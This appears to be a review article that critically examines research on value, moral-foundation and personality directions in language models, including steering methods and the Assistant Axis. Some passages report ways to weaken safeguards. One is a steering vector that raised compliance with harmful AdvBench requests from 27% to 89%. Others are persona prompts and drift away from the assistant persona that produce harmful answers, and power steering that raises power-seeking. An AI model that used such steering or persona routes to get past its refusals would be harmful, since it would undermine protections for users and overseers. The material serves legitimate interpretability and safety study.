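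| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Stimulation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Hedonism |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Achievement |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and nature | Power |

The values also form four groups: openness to change (self-direction and stimulation), self-enhancement (achievement and power), conservation (security, tradition and conformity) and self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism lies on the border between the first two.

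The circle makes a more precise prediction than the Big Five, whose correlations psychologists have to learn from data. If a model had a direction for each of the ten values and spaced them evenly around a circle, neighbors would be 36° apart, with a cosine similarity of .81. Values two, three and four steps apart would have similarities of .31, −.31 and −.81, and opposites would have −1. Human answers fit this ideal circle only approximately, so a model that had learned the human pattern perfectly would also deviate from these numbers.

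### How a shared component hides the circle

Suppose that every value direction also contains the same extra vector, perhaps because any text that expresses a value sounds principled. Let the parts that form the circle have length 1, and let the extra vector have length k and be perpendicular to all of them. The cosine similarity of two values separated by an angle θ is then

(k² + cos θ) / (k² + 1)

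With k = 2, neighboring values have a similarity of .96 and opposite values .60. All ten values now seem to point in roughly the same direction, although they still form a circle.

Subtracting the average of the ten directions solves the problem, because the parts that form the circle cancel out in the average and leave only the shared vector. Removing that vector restores the original angles. However, subtraction produces negative similarities even when there is no circle. Ten perpendicular directions of equal length, for example, would all have pairwise similarities of −.11 afterwards. Negative similarities are therefore evidence for Schwartz's theory only if they occur between values that the theory places opposite each other.

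### Controlled value vector activation

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a steering method called ConVA in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*. For each of the ten values, they trained linear probes to separate texts that express the value from texts that express its opposite, and used the probe weights as the value's direction.

In the researchers' first training texts, many of GPT-4o's positive examples of security were about digital or financial security, while the negative examples covered other subjects. Of the 25 most frequent words in the positive examples, 22 were not among the most frequent in the negative ones, so a probe could have learned to detect computers and money instead of the value. The researchers then had GPT-4o turn each positive example into a negative one by changing what the character does while keeping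 the setting and sentence structure. This reduced the number of such words from 22 to 8. About 100 pairs per value were enough.

Some of the flaw may remain. Jin and colleagues checked which tokens each vector makes more likely in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The achievement vector made "perseverance" more likely, but the security vector's top ten tokens included "Installing" and "/security".

Instead of a fixed steering coefficient, ConVA uses the smallest push that makes the probe confident:

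push = (target score − current score) / length of w

The score is the probe's output, w · h + b, before conversion to a probability. A probability of .9 corresponds to a score of 2.2. If the current score is −1.0 and w has length 2, the push is 3.2 / 2 = 1.6. If the score is already above the target, the activation stays as it is. The method repeats this at every layer where the probe is accurate, except the last five layers, where steering made the text less fluent. A separate classifier, called the gate, first checks whether the prompt relates to values and turns steering off if it doesn't.

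Three people judged the answers of Llama-2-7b-chat and found the intended value in 79% to 87% of answers with ConVA, 47% to 52% with difference-of-means steering, and 30% to 43% with a role-play prompt. ConVA worked about as well when the prompt told the model to play someone who violates the value. But Frising and Balcells found that a character description could cancel the effect of steering in Llama 3.3 70B. This difference may be because they used a fixed steering strength, while ConVA steers more strongly the further an activation is from the target.

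ConVA's stronger control also lowers accuracy. On four MMLU subjects, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 27.2% without the gate, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and to 45.5% with the gate. But the gate preserves accuracy by switching steering off, so this result doesn't measure how well the steered model reasons about questions that do involve values.

Jin and colleagues also compared the ten directions at layer 15 of Llama-2-7b-chat. Values in the same group tended to have similar directions, as the theory predicts, but so did some opposing values, such as security and self-direction. The researchers conclude that language models don't replicate the human value system.

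### Values with and without a prompt

A model can express a value such as tradition because the prompt asks for it, or because it would answer a particular question that way anyway. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for each case, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model answered questions from a collection of 26,334 that real users had asked chatbots, once without a system prompt and once with one that named and defined a value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The difference of means gave an "intrinsic" vector for the answers without a system prompt and a "prompted" vector for the others.

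Steering with both kinds of vector raised the target value on the English values questionnaire, by 1.86 points (intrinsic) and 2.44 points (prompted) on a six-point scale. The vectors also worked on Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean translations, although the researchers had extracted them from English text. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because Han and colleagues used the same questionnaire to choose the layer. Steering also changed behavior on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based adventure games that is less similar to the questionnaire. Steering toward power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering toward benevolence reduced both.

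The two vectors for a value partly overlap. Han and colleagues used singular value decomposition to separate the common part from the rest. For two vectors of equal length less than 90 degrees apart, this gives a shared axis midway between them and a second axis along their difference.

The prompted and intrinsic vectors differed in a similar way across values. When the researchers subtracted each intrinsic vector from its prompted counterpart, the ten differences had an average cosine similarity of .48 with each other. They then added the average difference to Qwen while a system prompt encouraged it to comply with harmful requests. The success rate on AdvBench, a set of such requests, rose from 27% to 89%. The prompted vectors therefore seem to share a general tendency to follow instructions, and a shared component like this could hide a circle. The part specific to the intrinsic vectors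 made the model's wording more varied but had little effect on the values it expressed. With the prompted vector's direction removed, the intrinsic vector raised the English questionnaire score by only 0.23 points.

Han and colleagues found the circle in the shared axes. In a principal component analysis of the ten axes at layer 14, the first two components explained 72.5% of the variance. A perfect circle would give 100%, and ten perpendicular directions of equal length would give 22%. The values therefore differ mostly within a plane, but this percentage doesn't show whether they follow Schwartz's order.

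The researchers checked the order by rotating and scaling the points to fit the theoretical circle as closely as possible. The fit for the four groups had an R² of about .6 to .7. Four points are easy to fit, though the researchers call this result strong. If the fitting procedure can also mirror the points, four random points fit the corners of a square with an average R² of .5, and reach .6 about a third of the time. The fit for all ten values was also better than chance, which is more convincing. The axes for the differences did not form a circle.

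### Twenty values and seven steering methods

*Steering Geometry*, by Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), tests the circle in the most detail, using 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart. Most of the data came from human-written arguments that crowdworkers labeled with the values they express. The researchers turned each argument into a question and a value-expressing answer, and had a language model write a neutral answer for contrast. They used 200 examples per value.

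The researchers compared two families of steering methods. One starts from how activations differ between the two kinds of answer, and the other searches for any vector that makes the model more likely to pick the value-expressing answer. After subtracting the average vector, they correlated the 190 cosine similarities with the theoretical ones. The table gives these rank correlations for two base models, and how much more often each model picked the value-expressing answer of the two when steered.

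| Method | Match with circle, Qwen3.5-9B | Match with circle, Llama 3.1-8B | Gain, Qwen (points) | Gain, Llama (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Based on activations* | | | | |
| Sparse autoencoder | .51 | .42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| Difference of means | .46 | .50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | .40 | .49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | .27 | .31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| *Based on output* | | | | |
| BiPO | .12 | .11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
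| OPT | .11 | −.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | .03 | −.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

None of the output-based methods matched the circle significantly. That makes sense, because many vectors can make a model prefer the right answer, and most of them needn't resemble the way the model represents the value. Abootorabi and colleagues report that output-based and activation-based methods steer about equally well. That is roughly true in Qwen, but in Llama three of the activation-based methods had more than twice the gain of any output-based one.

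The highest correlation, .51, accounts for only about a quarter of the variance. The researchers report a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for it, but they used a standard test when a Mantel test would have been more suitable.

Among the Qwen3.5 models, the match improved with size, from .25 in the smallest (0.8 billion parameters) to .46 in the one with 9 billion. Comparisons between model families are less reliable. Llama 3.1-8B has a match of .50 for difference of means where the paper compares methods, but .37 where it compares models. The paper doesn't explain this gap, which is about as large as many of the differences between families.

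Paraphrasing every question and answer hardly changed the match for difference of means in Qwen (.46 both times), so particular phrases can't explain it. The labels are a bigger concern, because crowdworkers could give one argument several values and probably combined neighboring values more often than opposing ones, which by itself would make the directions of neighbors similar. In a new sample where about half of the arguments had just one label, the match in Qwen fell to .32 for difference of means and .31 for the sparse autoencoder. Overlapping labels may therefore account for part of the original match, although the new sample also differed in other ways.

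### Does steering one value move its neighbors?

Abootorabi and colleagues steered the model toward each value and measured how its choices changed on questions about the other 19. Some vectors strongly affect all the values, and some values are easy to raise, so the researchers subtracted the average effect of each vector and the average change in each tested value. They then grouped the adjusted effects by the distance between the steered and tested values around the circle. With the activation-based methods, the adjusted effect tended to decline as distance increased. The rank correlation between distance and effect, with its sign reversed so that positive values indicate a decline, was between .33 and .83 in Qwen and between .43 and .99 in Llama. For the output-based methods, it was .20 or less in Qwen and negative in Llama.

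The researchers describe this as raising compatible values and suppressing opposing ones, but the adjusted numbers measure only relative effects. Suppose steering toward benevolence makes the model choose universalism answers 12 points more often and power answers 4 points more often, and the averages predict an increase of 8 points for each. The adjusted effects are then +4 for universalism and −4 for power, even though the model chose power answers more often than before.

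### The circle in questionnaire wording

Pellert and colleagues looked for the circle without using any answers or steering. They used several models to embed each of the 57 statements in the revised questionnaire. The statements share a frame ("It is important to him/her…"), so their raw embeddings are similar and negative correlations are largely missing. Pellert and colleagues removed the shared part by subtracting the average of all 57 embeddings from each one. This had a large effect on other questionnaires too. With the best model, Linq-Embed-Mistral, the difference between the lowest and highest item correlations in a Big Five questionnaire grew from .23 to .92.

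The researchers then compared the correlations between the 19 values in the embeddings with those in pooled human data from 49 countries. The two sets correlated at .74, so the embeddings explained 55% of the variance in the human correlations. When the researchers placed the values on a plane, with similar ones close together, the values formed a rough circle. Universalism and power were on nearly opposite sides, as were self-direction and conformity.

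The questionnaire and the theory are available online, so the embedding model's training data may have included descriptions of the circle. The researchers think this probably had little effect because their prompts didn't mention the theory. They also used Schwartz's scoring key to assign statements to the 19 values, so the values did not emerge from the embeddings alone.

### Why the studies disagree about opposites

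The studies probably disagree partly because they treated the shared component differently. Jin and colleagues report plain cosine similarities. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average, as did Pellert and colleagues, and the principal component analysis used by Han and colleagues normally does the same. The ConVA directions for security and self-direction could therefore be similar and still fall on opposite sides of a circle once the average is subtracted.

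A shared component of equal size can't be the whole explanation, because it would make all opposing pairs similar, and Jin and colleagues single out only some. The training texts may have linked security with self-direction. For example, a character who saves money and plans ahead is both careful and self-reliant. The studies also used different models and different methods of finding directions. Subtracting the average from each of the ten ConVA directions would show how much of the disagreement remains.

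Cosine similarities computed after subtracting the average show how the values are arranged relative to one another. Steering normally adds the whole vector, including the shared component, so the similarities computed without subtracting it show how far steering toward security also moves the activations toward self-direction.

### Could the circle come from the definitions?

Han and colleagues put definitions of the values in their system prompts and gave the same definitions to the judge that sorted the answers, so both the prompted and the intrinsic vectors could reflect how Schwartz defines his values. If the definitions of neighboring values used the same words, that alone might arrange the vectors in a circle.

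The words repeated across the definitions don't match the order of the values around the circle closely enough for that. "Welfare" links universalism to its neighbor benevolence, and "social" links power to its neighbor achievement. But "people" links universalism to its opposite, power, and "personal" links benevolence to its opposite, achievement.

A much more serious alternative is that the circle comes from the meaning of the value definitions. Pellert and colleagues' result shows that a model can approximate the circle well just by representing what short descriptions of values mean. The directions in Qwen and Llama could arise the same way. This would also explain much of why steering one value affects others, since a vector that makes text about helping friends more likely should also make answers about helping strangers more likely. The game results are harder to explain by definitions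 alone, but they cover only power and benevolence, so they can't establish a circle.

A stricter test would use pairs of values whose similarity in wording differs from their correlation in human data. Researchers could predict how similar two value directions are from both the human correlation and the similarity of the definitions. If the human correlation improved the prediction, the model would have learned something about which values the same people tend to hold. Otherwise, the model's circle would probably reflect only what the words mean.

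## Moral foundations

Schwartz's values include goals such as pleasure and achievement, which often have little to do with right and wrong. Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, deals only with moral judgment. According to the theory, people judge actions by several distinct concerns, called foundations. The original list had five foundations, and liberty was added later.

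| Foundation | Concern | Example of a violation | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Suffering and kindness | A girl laughs at a classmate who forgets her lines | Individualizing |
| Fairness | Justice and cheating | A student copies in an exam | Individualizing |
| Liberty | Freedom from oppression | A landlord forbids tenants to hold meetings | Individualizing |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | A player helps the rival team to win | Binding |
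| Authority | Respect for leaders and traditions | A pupil shouts at a teacher | Binding |
| Sanctity | Purity, as against degradation | A visitor tells obscene jokes in a shrine | Binding |

The individualizing foundations are about protecting individual people, and the binding foundations are about holding groups together. People who give more weight to the binding foundations tend to be more conservative.

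Psychologists disagree about whether the two groups are universal. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) reports data from 1,282 Norwegians who answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers the original five foundations. Care and fairness correlated at .61, the three binding foundations correlated with each other at .64 to .67, and no correlation between foundations from different groups exceeded .37. This fits the theory well, but Mohammad Atari and colleagues found that in many societies the foundations form one connected network instead of two clusters. Their revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, also splits fairness into equality and proportionality.

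Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray make a more basic objection. In their theory of dyadic morality, moral judgments are based largely on perceived harm, so someone who condemns flag burning sees it as hurting the country. The foundations would then be different kinds of perceived harm rather than separate sources of judgment.

### Recognizing a concern and endorsing it

A model recognizes a moral foundation if it detects that a text is about a concern such as cruelty, betrayal or impurity. It endorses the foundation if it gives that concern weight in its own judgments. A historian of religion can recognize the purity rules in an old text without following any of them. A language model has to recognize all the foundations to continue texts by people with very different moral views.

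Moral concerns can also group differently in recognition than in endorsement. A story about oppression usually involves someone in power, so recognizing liberty and recognizing authority probably draw on similar information, but a person who cares a lot about liberty may care little about obedience. The individualizing and binding groups describe which concerns the same people endorse, so there is no strong reason to expect those groups among directions that only represent topics.

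To find a direction for endorsement, researchers could keep the event fixed and vary the narrator's attitude. For example, one narrator would condemn a player for helping the rival team, and another would see nothing wrong with it. The two studies that extract directions from moral scenes didn't do this, so their directions are mainly evidence about recognition.

### Six probes and morality in general

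*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained a linear probe for each of the six foundations at each of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B, a base model. Each probe learned to separate 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral sentences with matching topic, length and structure. For every foundation, the probe at some layer reached perfect accuracy, but a perfect score on a test of only 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

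A probe for care could pass this test by detecting anything morally charged, without distinguishing cruelty from cheating. If all six probes did that, their directions would be nearly identical. A shared component, like the one that can hide the circle of values, could instead make them overlap only partly. The average cosine similarity between the directions at layer 7 was .26. If they are perpendicular apart from a shared component for morality in general, that component would account for about a quarter of each direction's squared length.

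Reblitz-Richardson argues that the shared part is specifically moral, because probes built in the same way for six other concepts had an average similarity of only .013. However, those concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) have little to do with one another, whereas the six foundations are all moral concepts. Probes for six sports would probably share a "sport" component too, so a fairer comparison would use six related non-moral categories. Six kinds of emotional event would be especially useful, because the shared part could be emotional intensity. Reblitz-Richardson says the main control still missing is one for emotion.

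Training each probe to separate one foundation from the other five would remove most of what the probes share, because detecting morality in general wouldn't help tell the foundations apart.

### Do the two human groups appear?

The table compares the probe similarities at layer 7 with the correlations from the Norwegian questionnaire, which doesn't cover liberty.

| Pair | Correlation in people | Cosine similarity in OLMo-2 1B |
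|---|---|---|
| Loyalty, authority | .67 | .33 |
| Authority, sanctity | .65 | .30 |
| Loyalty, sanctity | .64 | .24 |
| Care, fairness | .61 | .26 |
| Care, loyalty | .37 | .25 |
| Care, sanctity | .32 | .23 |
| Fairness, loyalty | .30 | .29 |
| Fairness, sanctity | .22 | .20 |
| Care, authority | .18 | .19 |
| Fairness, authority | .08 | .29 |

The two columns correlate at about .45, which is weak evidence with only ten pairs. They differ most clearly on fairness and authority, which are nearly unrelated in people but among the more similar pairs in the model. Liberty also has a similarity of .32 with both loyalty and authority, higher than with care or fairness. We would expect this if the probes respond to situations involving power and groups.

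With all six foundations included, similarities within the two human groups averaged only .005 more than similarities between them. Reblitz-Richardson tested this difference by comparing the human grouping with every other way to split six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten possible splits in total, so the p-value could not be lower than .10, and the test could not reach the usual .05 threshold. The human grouping ranked fourth or lower at every layer. Results were similar in OLMo-2 7B and in OLMoE-1B-7B, which activates only some of its parameters for each token.

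The study highlights that a clustering algorithm paired care with sanctity at 10 of the 16 layers, and suggests that both concern protection. But in all three published similarity tables, care and sanctity are less similar than the average pair. The algorithm may have paired them only because neither was close to anything else.

The directions also depend heavily on the texts used to compute them. Reblitz-Richardson computed new directions in OLMo-2 7B from 30 moral scenes that psychologists had written and validated. Their cosine similarities with the difference-of-means directions from the original sentences ranged from .07 (authority) to .21 (liberty), which is above chance but very low for two directions that are supposed to represent the same foundation.

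Another experiment used dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as one in which a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. About 12% of the squared length of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane spanned by the directions of its two foundations, compared with 4% for unrelated pairs of foundations. Reblitz-Richardson interprets most of the remainder as a representation of moral conflict itself. The remainder could also reflect narrative style, which the study mentions, or noise, since each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs.

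### From moral scenes to Reddit posts

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied the original five foundations in 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They started from the same kind of validated one-sentence scenes, in which the reader sees someone do something wrong, and used GPT-5-mini to expand the set to more than 200 scenes per foundation. Another set describes behavior that breaks convention but isn't immoral. The vector for a foundation is the difference between the average last-token activations for its scenes and for the unconventional ones.

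To test the vectors on ordinary language, the researchers projected onto them Reddit posts that people had already labeled by foundation. In the seven base models, posts about each vector's foundation had higher average projections on that vector than non-moral posts did, at least at the vector's best layer.

The separation was modest, though. One of the study's measures is how often a random post about a foundation has a higher projection than a random non-moral post, where chance would give 50%. The median across base models ranged from 56% for loyalty to 61% for authority, which hardly supports the description of the foundations as "highly separable". Poor transfer between one-sentence scenes and Reddit arguments, which are very different texts, may be part of the reason.

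Yu and colleagues then contrasted the foundations with one another, which removes morality in general. The two human groups did not appear here either:

- Loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in all 14 models.
- Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14.
- Sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12 of the 14, although people who endorse sanctity also tend to endorse loyalty and authority.

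The first two results are more credible because they agree with the OLMo probes. The third result disagrees with the probes, since sanctity and authority were one of the most similar pairs in OLMo-2 1B. A small distance in this test can also mean that the vector worked badly on Reddit posts, and loyalty had the weakest vectors.

Yu and colleagues conclude that models separate morality into several dimensions instead of one harm dimension, and they see this as support for Moral Foundations Theory. But a model can distinguish betrayal from cruelty because they are different topics, even if people condemn both for the harm they perceive. A fairer test would check whether perceived harm predicts the model's moral judgments equally well for every foundation.

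### Features for moral topics

The researchers also looked for sparse autoencoder features in four of the models. At every fourth layer, they chose the ten features whose vectors were most similar to each foundation's vector. GPT-5.1 used the web texts that most activated these features to describe what they respond to, and five people checked the descriptions.

Many of the features seem to represent topics. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, features assigned to care respond to atrocities and to child health, and features assigned to authority respond to food safety guidance and to job titles containing "assistant". One "fairness" feature responds to the quality of evidence in medical studies. No feature was confidently labeled as loyalty. The paper says that care splits into physical suffering and emotional distress, but its table lists the example feature for emotional distress under authority,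 as a feature for organizational management.

### Steering the answers to questionnaires

Yu and colleagues next tested whether adding the vectors changes what the models say they endorse. They added each vector at up to 20% of the usual length of the activations and measured the models' answers to the MFQ-2. Scores for the matching foundation rose and fell nearly in proportion to the strength of the added vector in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. The effects were fairly small. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest addition changed a score by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale, based on the reported slope of 1.42. Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested.

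The figure of 68 out of 70 is weaker evidence than it looks. A small push in any direction, even a random one, tends to have a roughly proportional effect, and the researchers searched every layer for the steepest rise. With dozens of layers, a random vector might often pass too, but they didn't test any random vectors. The main results also cover only the foundation each vector was meant to match, so a vector that raised every answer would count as a success.

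Steering with the ten features combined had a larger effect than steering with the ordinary vector in 17 of 20 cases. It also reduced MMLU accuracy more in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by up to 3.45 points, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary vector.

A second test used a vector that runs from authority to care and a 21-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values. Steering toward care should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. The changes had the expected sign in 43 of 56 cases. The scoring subtracts each model's average answer, so a general tendency to agree can't explain this result. But many of the changes were tiny. In the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, none of the four values moved by more than about 0.03 points on a six-point scale.

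The last measure, which the paper calls behavioral, was a single question about political views. Steering toward care should make the answer more liberal, but it did so in only four models. It made the answer more conservative in six and had almost no effect in the other four. The paper nevertheless reports in its main text that steering recovered the link between binding foundations and conservatism. All three measures are self-descriptions, so none tests behavior.

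It is also unclear why a vector built from scenes of cruelty should make a model endorse kindness. The vector may make suffering more prominent while the model processes a question, so that the model rates a statement about compassion as more important. In that case, recognizing suffering would affect what the model endorses, but the vector would not represent endorsement.

### Persona prompts and activation addition in Norwegian

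Andersen and Dichas compared prompting with steering on the 30-item Norwegian questionnaire. Each foundation has six items, so its score runs from 6 to 36. Three of their six models failed an attention check, and their nearly flat answers happened to resemble the human average. The three that passed were Gemma 4-E4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

Persona prompts worked well in these three. One prompt described a person who cares most about protecting individuals, and another described one who cares most about community and tradition. Switching between them moved the two groups of foundations in the expected directions by a combined 20.0 to 32.6 points out of a possible 60.

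Another prompt described an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent. The researchers measured how far each model was from the average Norwegian with the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to gaps in directions where people vary more. For a single foundation, it is (gap / standard deviation)². Gemma scored 33.0 on care, compared with a human mean of 26.7 and a standard deviation of 4.2, so care alone would give (6.3 / 4.2)² = 2.25. Across all five foundations, the prompt reduced the distance by 44% in Gemma, 62% in Qwen3-14B and 77% in Qwen3-8B. The prompt also described the model's moral views as moderate, which could have brought extreme scores closer to the average without any knowledge of Norway.

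When a prompt gives a model a role, the scores may reflect the role rather than the model. With the answer scale reversed, Qwen3-8B passed the attention check about 30% of the time without the survey prompt and 98% of the time with it. The prompt therefore changed whether this model answered the questions sensibly, in addition to shifting its moral profile.

For activation addition, Andersen and Dichas computed each vector from a single pair of contrasting sentences and added it at layer 15 with a coefficient of 5. The table shows the results for Gemma.

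| Condition | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.42 |
| Toward loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 5.67 |
| Toward betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 1.87 |
| Individualizing | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 | 8.34 |
| Binding | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 | 8.65 |
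| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

The loyalty vector raised authority and sanctity more than loyalty. The individualizing vector had the opposite of its intended effect, lowering care and raising all three binding foundations. Steering toward betrayal brought Gemma closest to the Norwegian average, but only because it made the five scores more alike, so a small distance from that average doesn't prove that the steering worked. In the two Qwen models, the loyalty vector nearly erased the differences between foundations. In Qwen3-14B, the individualizing and binding vectors pushed the scores close to the minimum.

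These failures are stronger evidence against this setup than against activation steering in general. A single pair of sentences is very little data, and the researchers chose the coefficient using NorMistral-7B, one of the models that failed the attention check. Yu and colleagues averaged over about 200 scenes per foundation and scaled each push to the size of the activations, which probably explains why their models kept most of their accuracy on MMLU.

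## How post-training moves models along personality directions

Yu and colleagues found moral directions in base models, which have learned only to continue text. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning comes next and teaches the model to favor the better of two answers, often through direct preference optimization (DPO). The finished model has a default character, which it uses unless the prompt specifies another.

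Post-training could create a direction for a trait, such as extraversion, that the base model lacked. It could also change the angles between existing directions or shift the model's activations along them. Suppose a base model's directions for extraversion and agreeableness are 80 degrees apart, and its activations for ordinary questions have an average projection of 2 on extraversion. Post-training might reduce the angle to 60 degrees. It might instead leave the directions unchanged and lower the average projection to 1, which would make the assistant more reserved. Each of these three changes needs separate evidence, and most studies cover only one.

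### Trait directions early in pretraining

The evidence is strongest that personality directions exist before post-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers publish intermediate versions. The usual method for extracting persona vectors needs a system prompt, which base models haven't learned to follow, so the researchers described a fictional person called Alex and had the model continue a text about what Alex would do, for example after finding a neighbor's lost wallet. The rest of the method was the usual one, including the use of a judge to filter the continuations.

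Activations change in size during training, so the researchers set each push to a fixed fraction of the average activation length in the model they were steering.

Steering already worked after 0.22% of pretraining. Earlier versions couldn't write coherent text in character, so the directions may have existed before the method could find them. The traits developed at different speeds. The evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, but the humor vector barely worked even at the end of pretraining. In Apertus-8B, a model with different training data, the directions were present in the earliest available version, 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

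Vectors from these base versions also steered the finished assistant, although vectors from later versions worked better. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about .3 with the directions at the end of pretraining. If only the final direction affects the text, a vector with that similarity pushes the model 30% as far as the final direction would, while a random vector barely moves it. A partial match is therefore enough for some steering, but the effects were not large. In a comparison of different kinds of extraction text, steering raised the average evil score by 10 to 13 points out of 100.

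Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only changes how strongly it is expressed. Their results support the claim that the directions exist before post-training. But if a vector with a similarity of .3 can steer a model, successfully steering the assistant doesn't show that post-training left the direction unchanged.

The researchers also compared the stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of the impoliteness vector but strengthened that of the evil vector. DPO weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors, and the final stage of reinforcement learning changed little. These results describe how strongly a model responds to steering, not how it behaves without steering. The researchers attribute the evil vector's larger effect after supervised fine-tuning to easier extraction from instruction-tuned models,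 but that can't explain the increase in the transfer tests, where all the vectors came from base models.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the default assistant's position relative to 275 other roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to help write the list of roles and five system prompts for each. Every model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. A judge sorted the responses by whether the model fully took on the role, partly took it on while still identifying as an AI, or refused. The researchers averaged the activations over the response tokens to get a vector for each role, with separate vectors for full and partial role-playing.

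They then ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors. The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with the roles' positions on it correlating above .92 between models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants are at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans are at the other. The default assistant is near the evaluator end, 3% of the component's range from the edge. On each of the next nine components, it is at least 27% of the range from either edge.

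The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average for fully played roles. Its cosine similarity with the first component is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

Partial role-playing may account for some of the first component, because partially role-played responses mention being an AI and fully role-played ones don't. A list of roles with fewer supernatural characters might also have a different first component. However, Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 240 traits instead of roles and found a similar contrast, with "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at one end and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other.

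The table gives some of the traits whose vectors are most and least similar to the default assistant's activations.

| Model | Most similar | Least similar |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | calm, methodical, conscientious | petty, zealous, disorganized |
| Qwen 3 32B | meticulous, earnest, generous | flippant, impulsive, irreverent |
| Llama 3.3 70B | patient, diplomatic, supportive | petty, sarcastic, edgy |

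In Big Five terms, this character is conscientious, agreeable and low in neuroticism. The study didn't compute Big Five scores, so this description is translated from individual trait words. The study also compares the assistant with other characters played by the same post-trained model, so the comparison doesn't measure how far post-training moved the assistant.

Steering along the axis changes the models' behavior. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the assistant end and told it to be an economist, its output included the claim that it was born in São Paulo. Steering Llama and Gemma further from the assistant end produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with prompts that assigned them a character meant to extract harmful answers.

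### Was the axis there before post-training?

To find out what the axis represents in a model without post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times for each opening at each steering strength.

Steering toward the assistant end produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Both models described themselves with more agreeable words, such as "friendly" and "kind". Gemma also used fewer extraverted words ("outgoing") and neurotic ones ("anxious"), while Llama used fewer words for openness ("creative"). The researchers conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters in the pretraining data and picks up other associations, such as being an AI, during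 post-training.

This is the closest these experiments come to linking the assistant's internal position with the Big Five. But the base models were only writing self-descriptions, which a language model sorted into categories. The axis may have made them write a different kind of document, such as a therapist's professional profile, which would use words like "kind" and "helpful" whatever the therapist is like.

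*Story Imprinting* (2026) offers behavioral evidence that models treat the assistant as similar to certain humans. It describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 on stories about people with odd habits. When told not to do something, the helpful characters started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. In ordinary chats afterwards, the assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit more often than the dismissive characters' habit, though none of the characters was an AI. Fine-tuned base models showed the same preference for similar characters. These results fit the idea of inheritance, but they only show how a new habit spreads between similar characters, not where the assistant's original traits came from.

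### Drift during conversation

The assistant's position changes with the subject of the conversation. Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant end in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

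Much of the "drift" depends on what the user has just written, so it isn't only a gradual loss of character. A regression on the meaning of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's next position, but only 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since its previous response. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near the assistant end. Users moved it away when they shared painful feelings or pressed it to describe its inner experience. The topic could affect the position directly, since an answer about grief differs from one about code even if the same character gives both.

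Models were also more likely to answer a harmful question in the second turn if the role they played in the first had moved them further from the assistant end of the axis (r = .39 to .52). But "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant end, and the demon gave more harmful answers, so the axis isn't simply a scale from good to bad.

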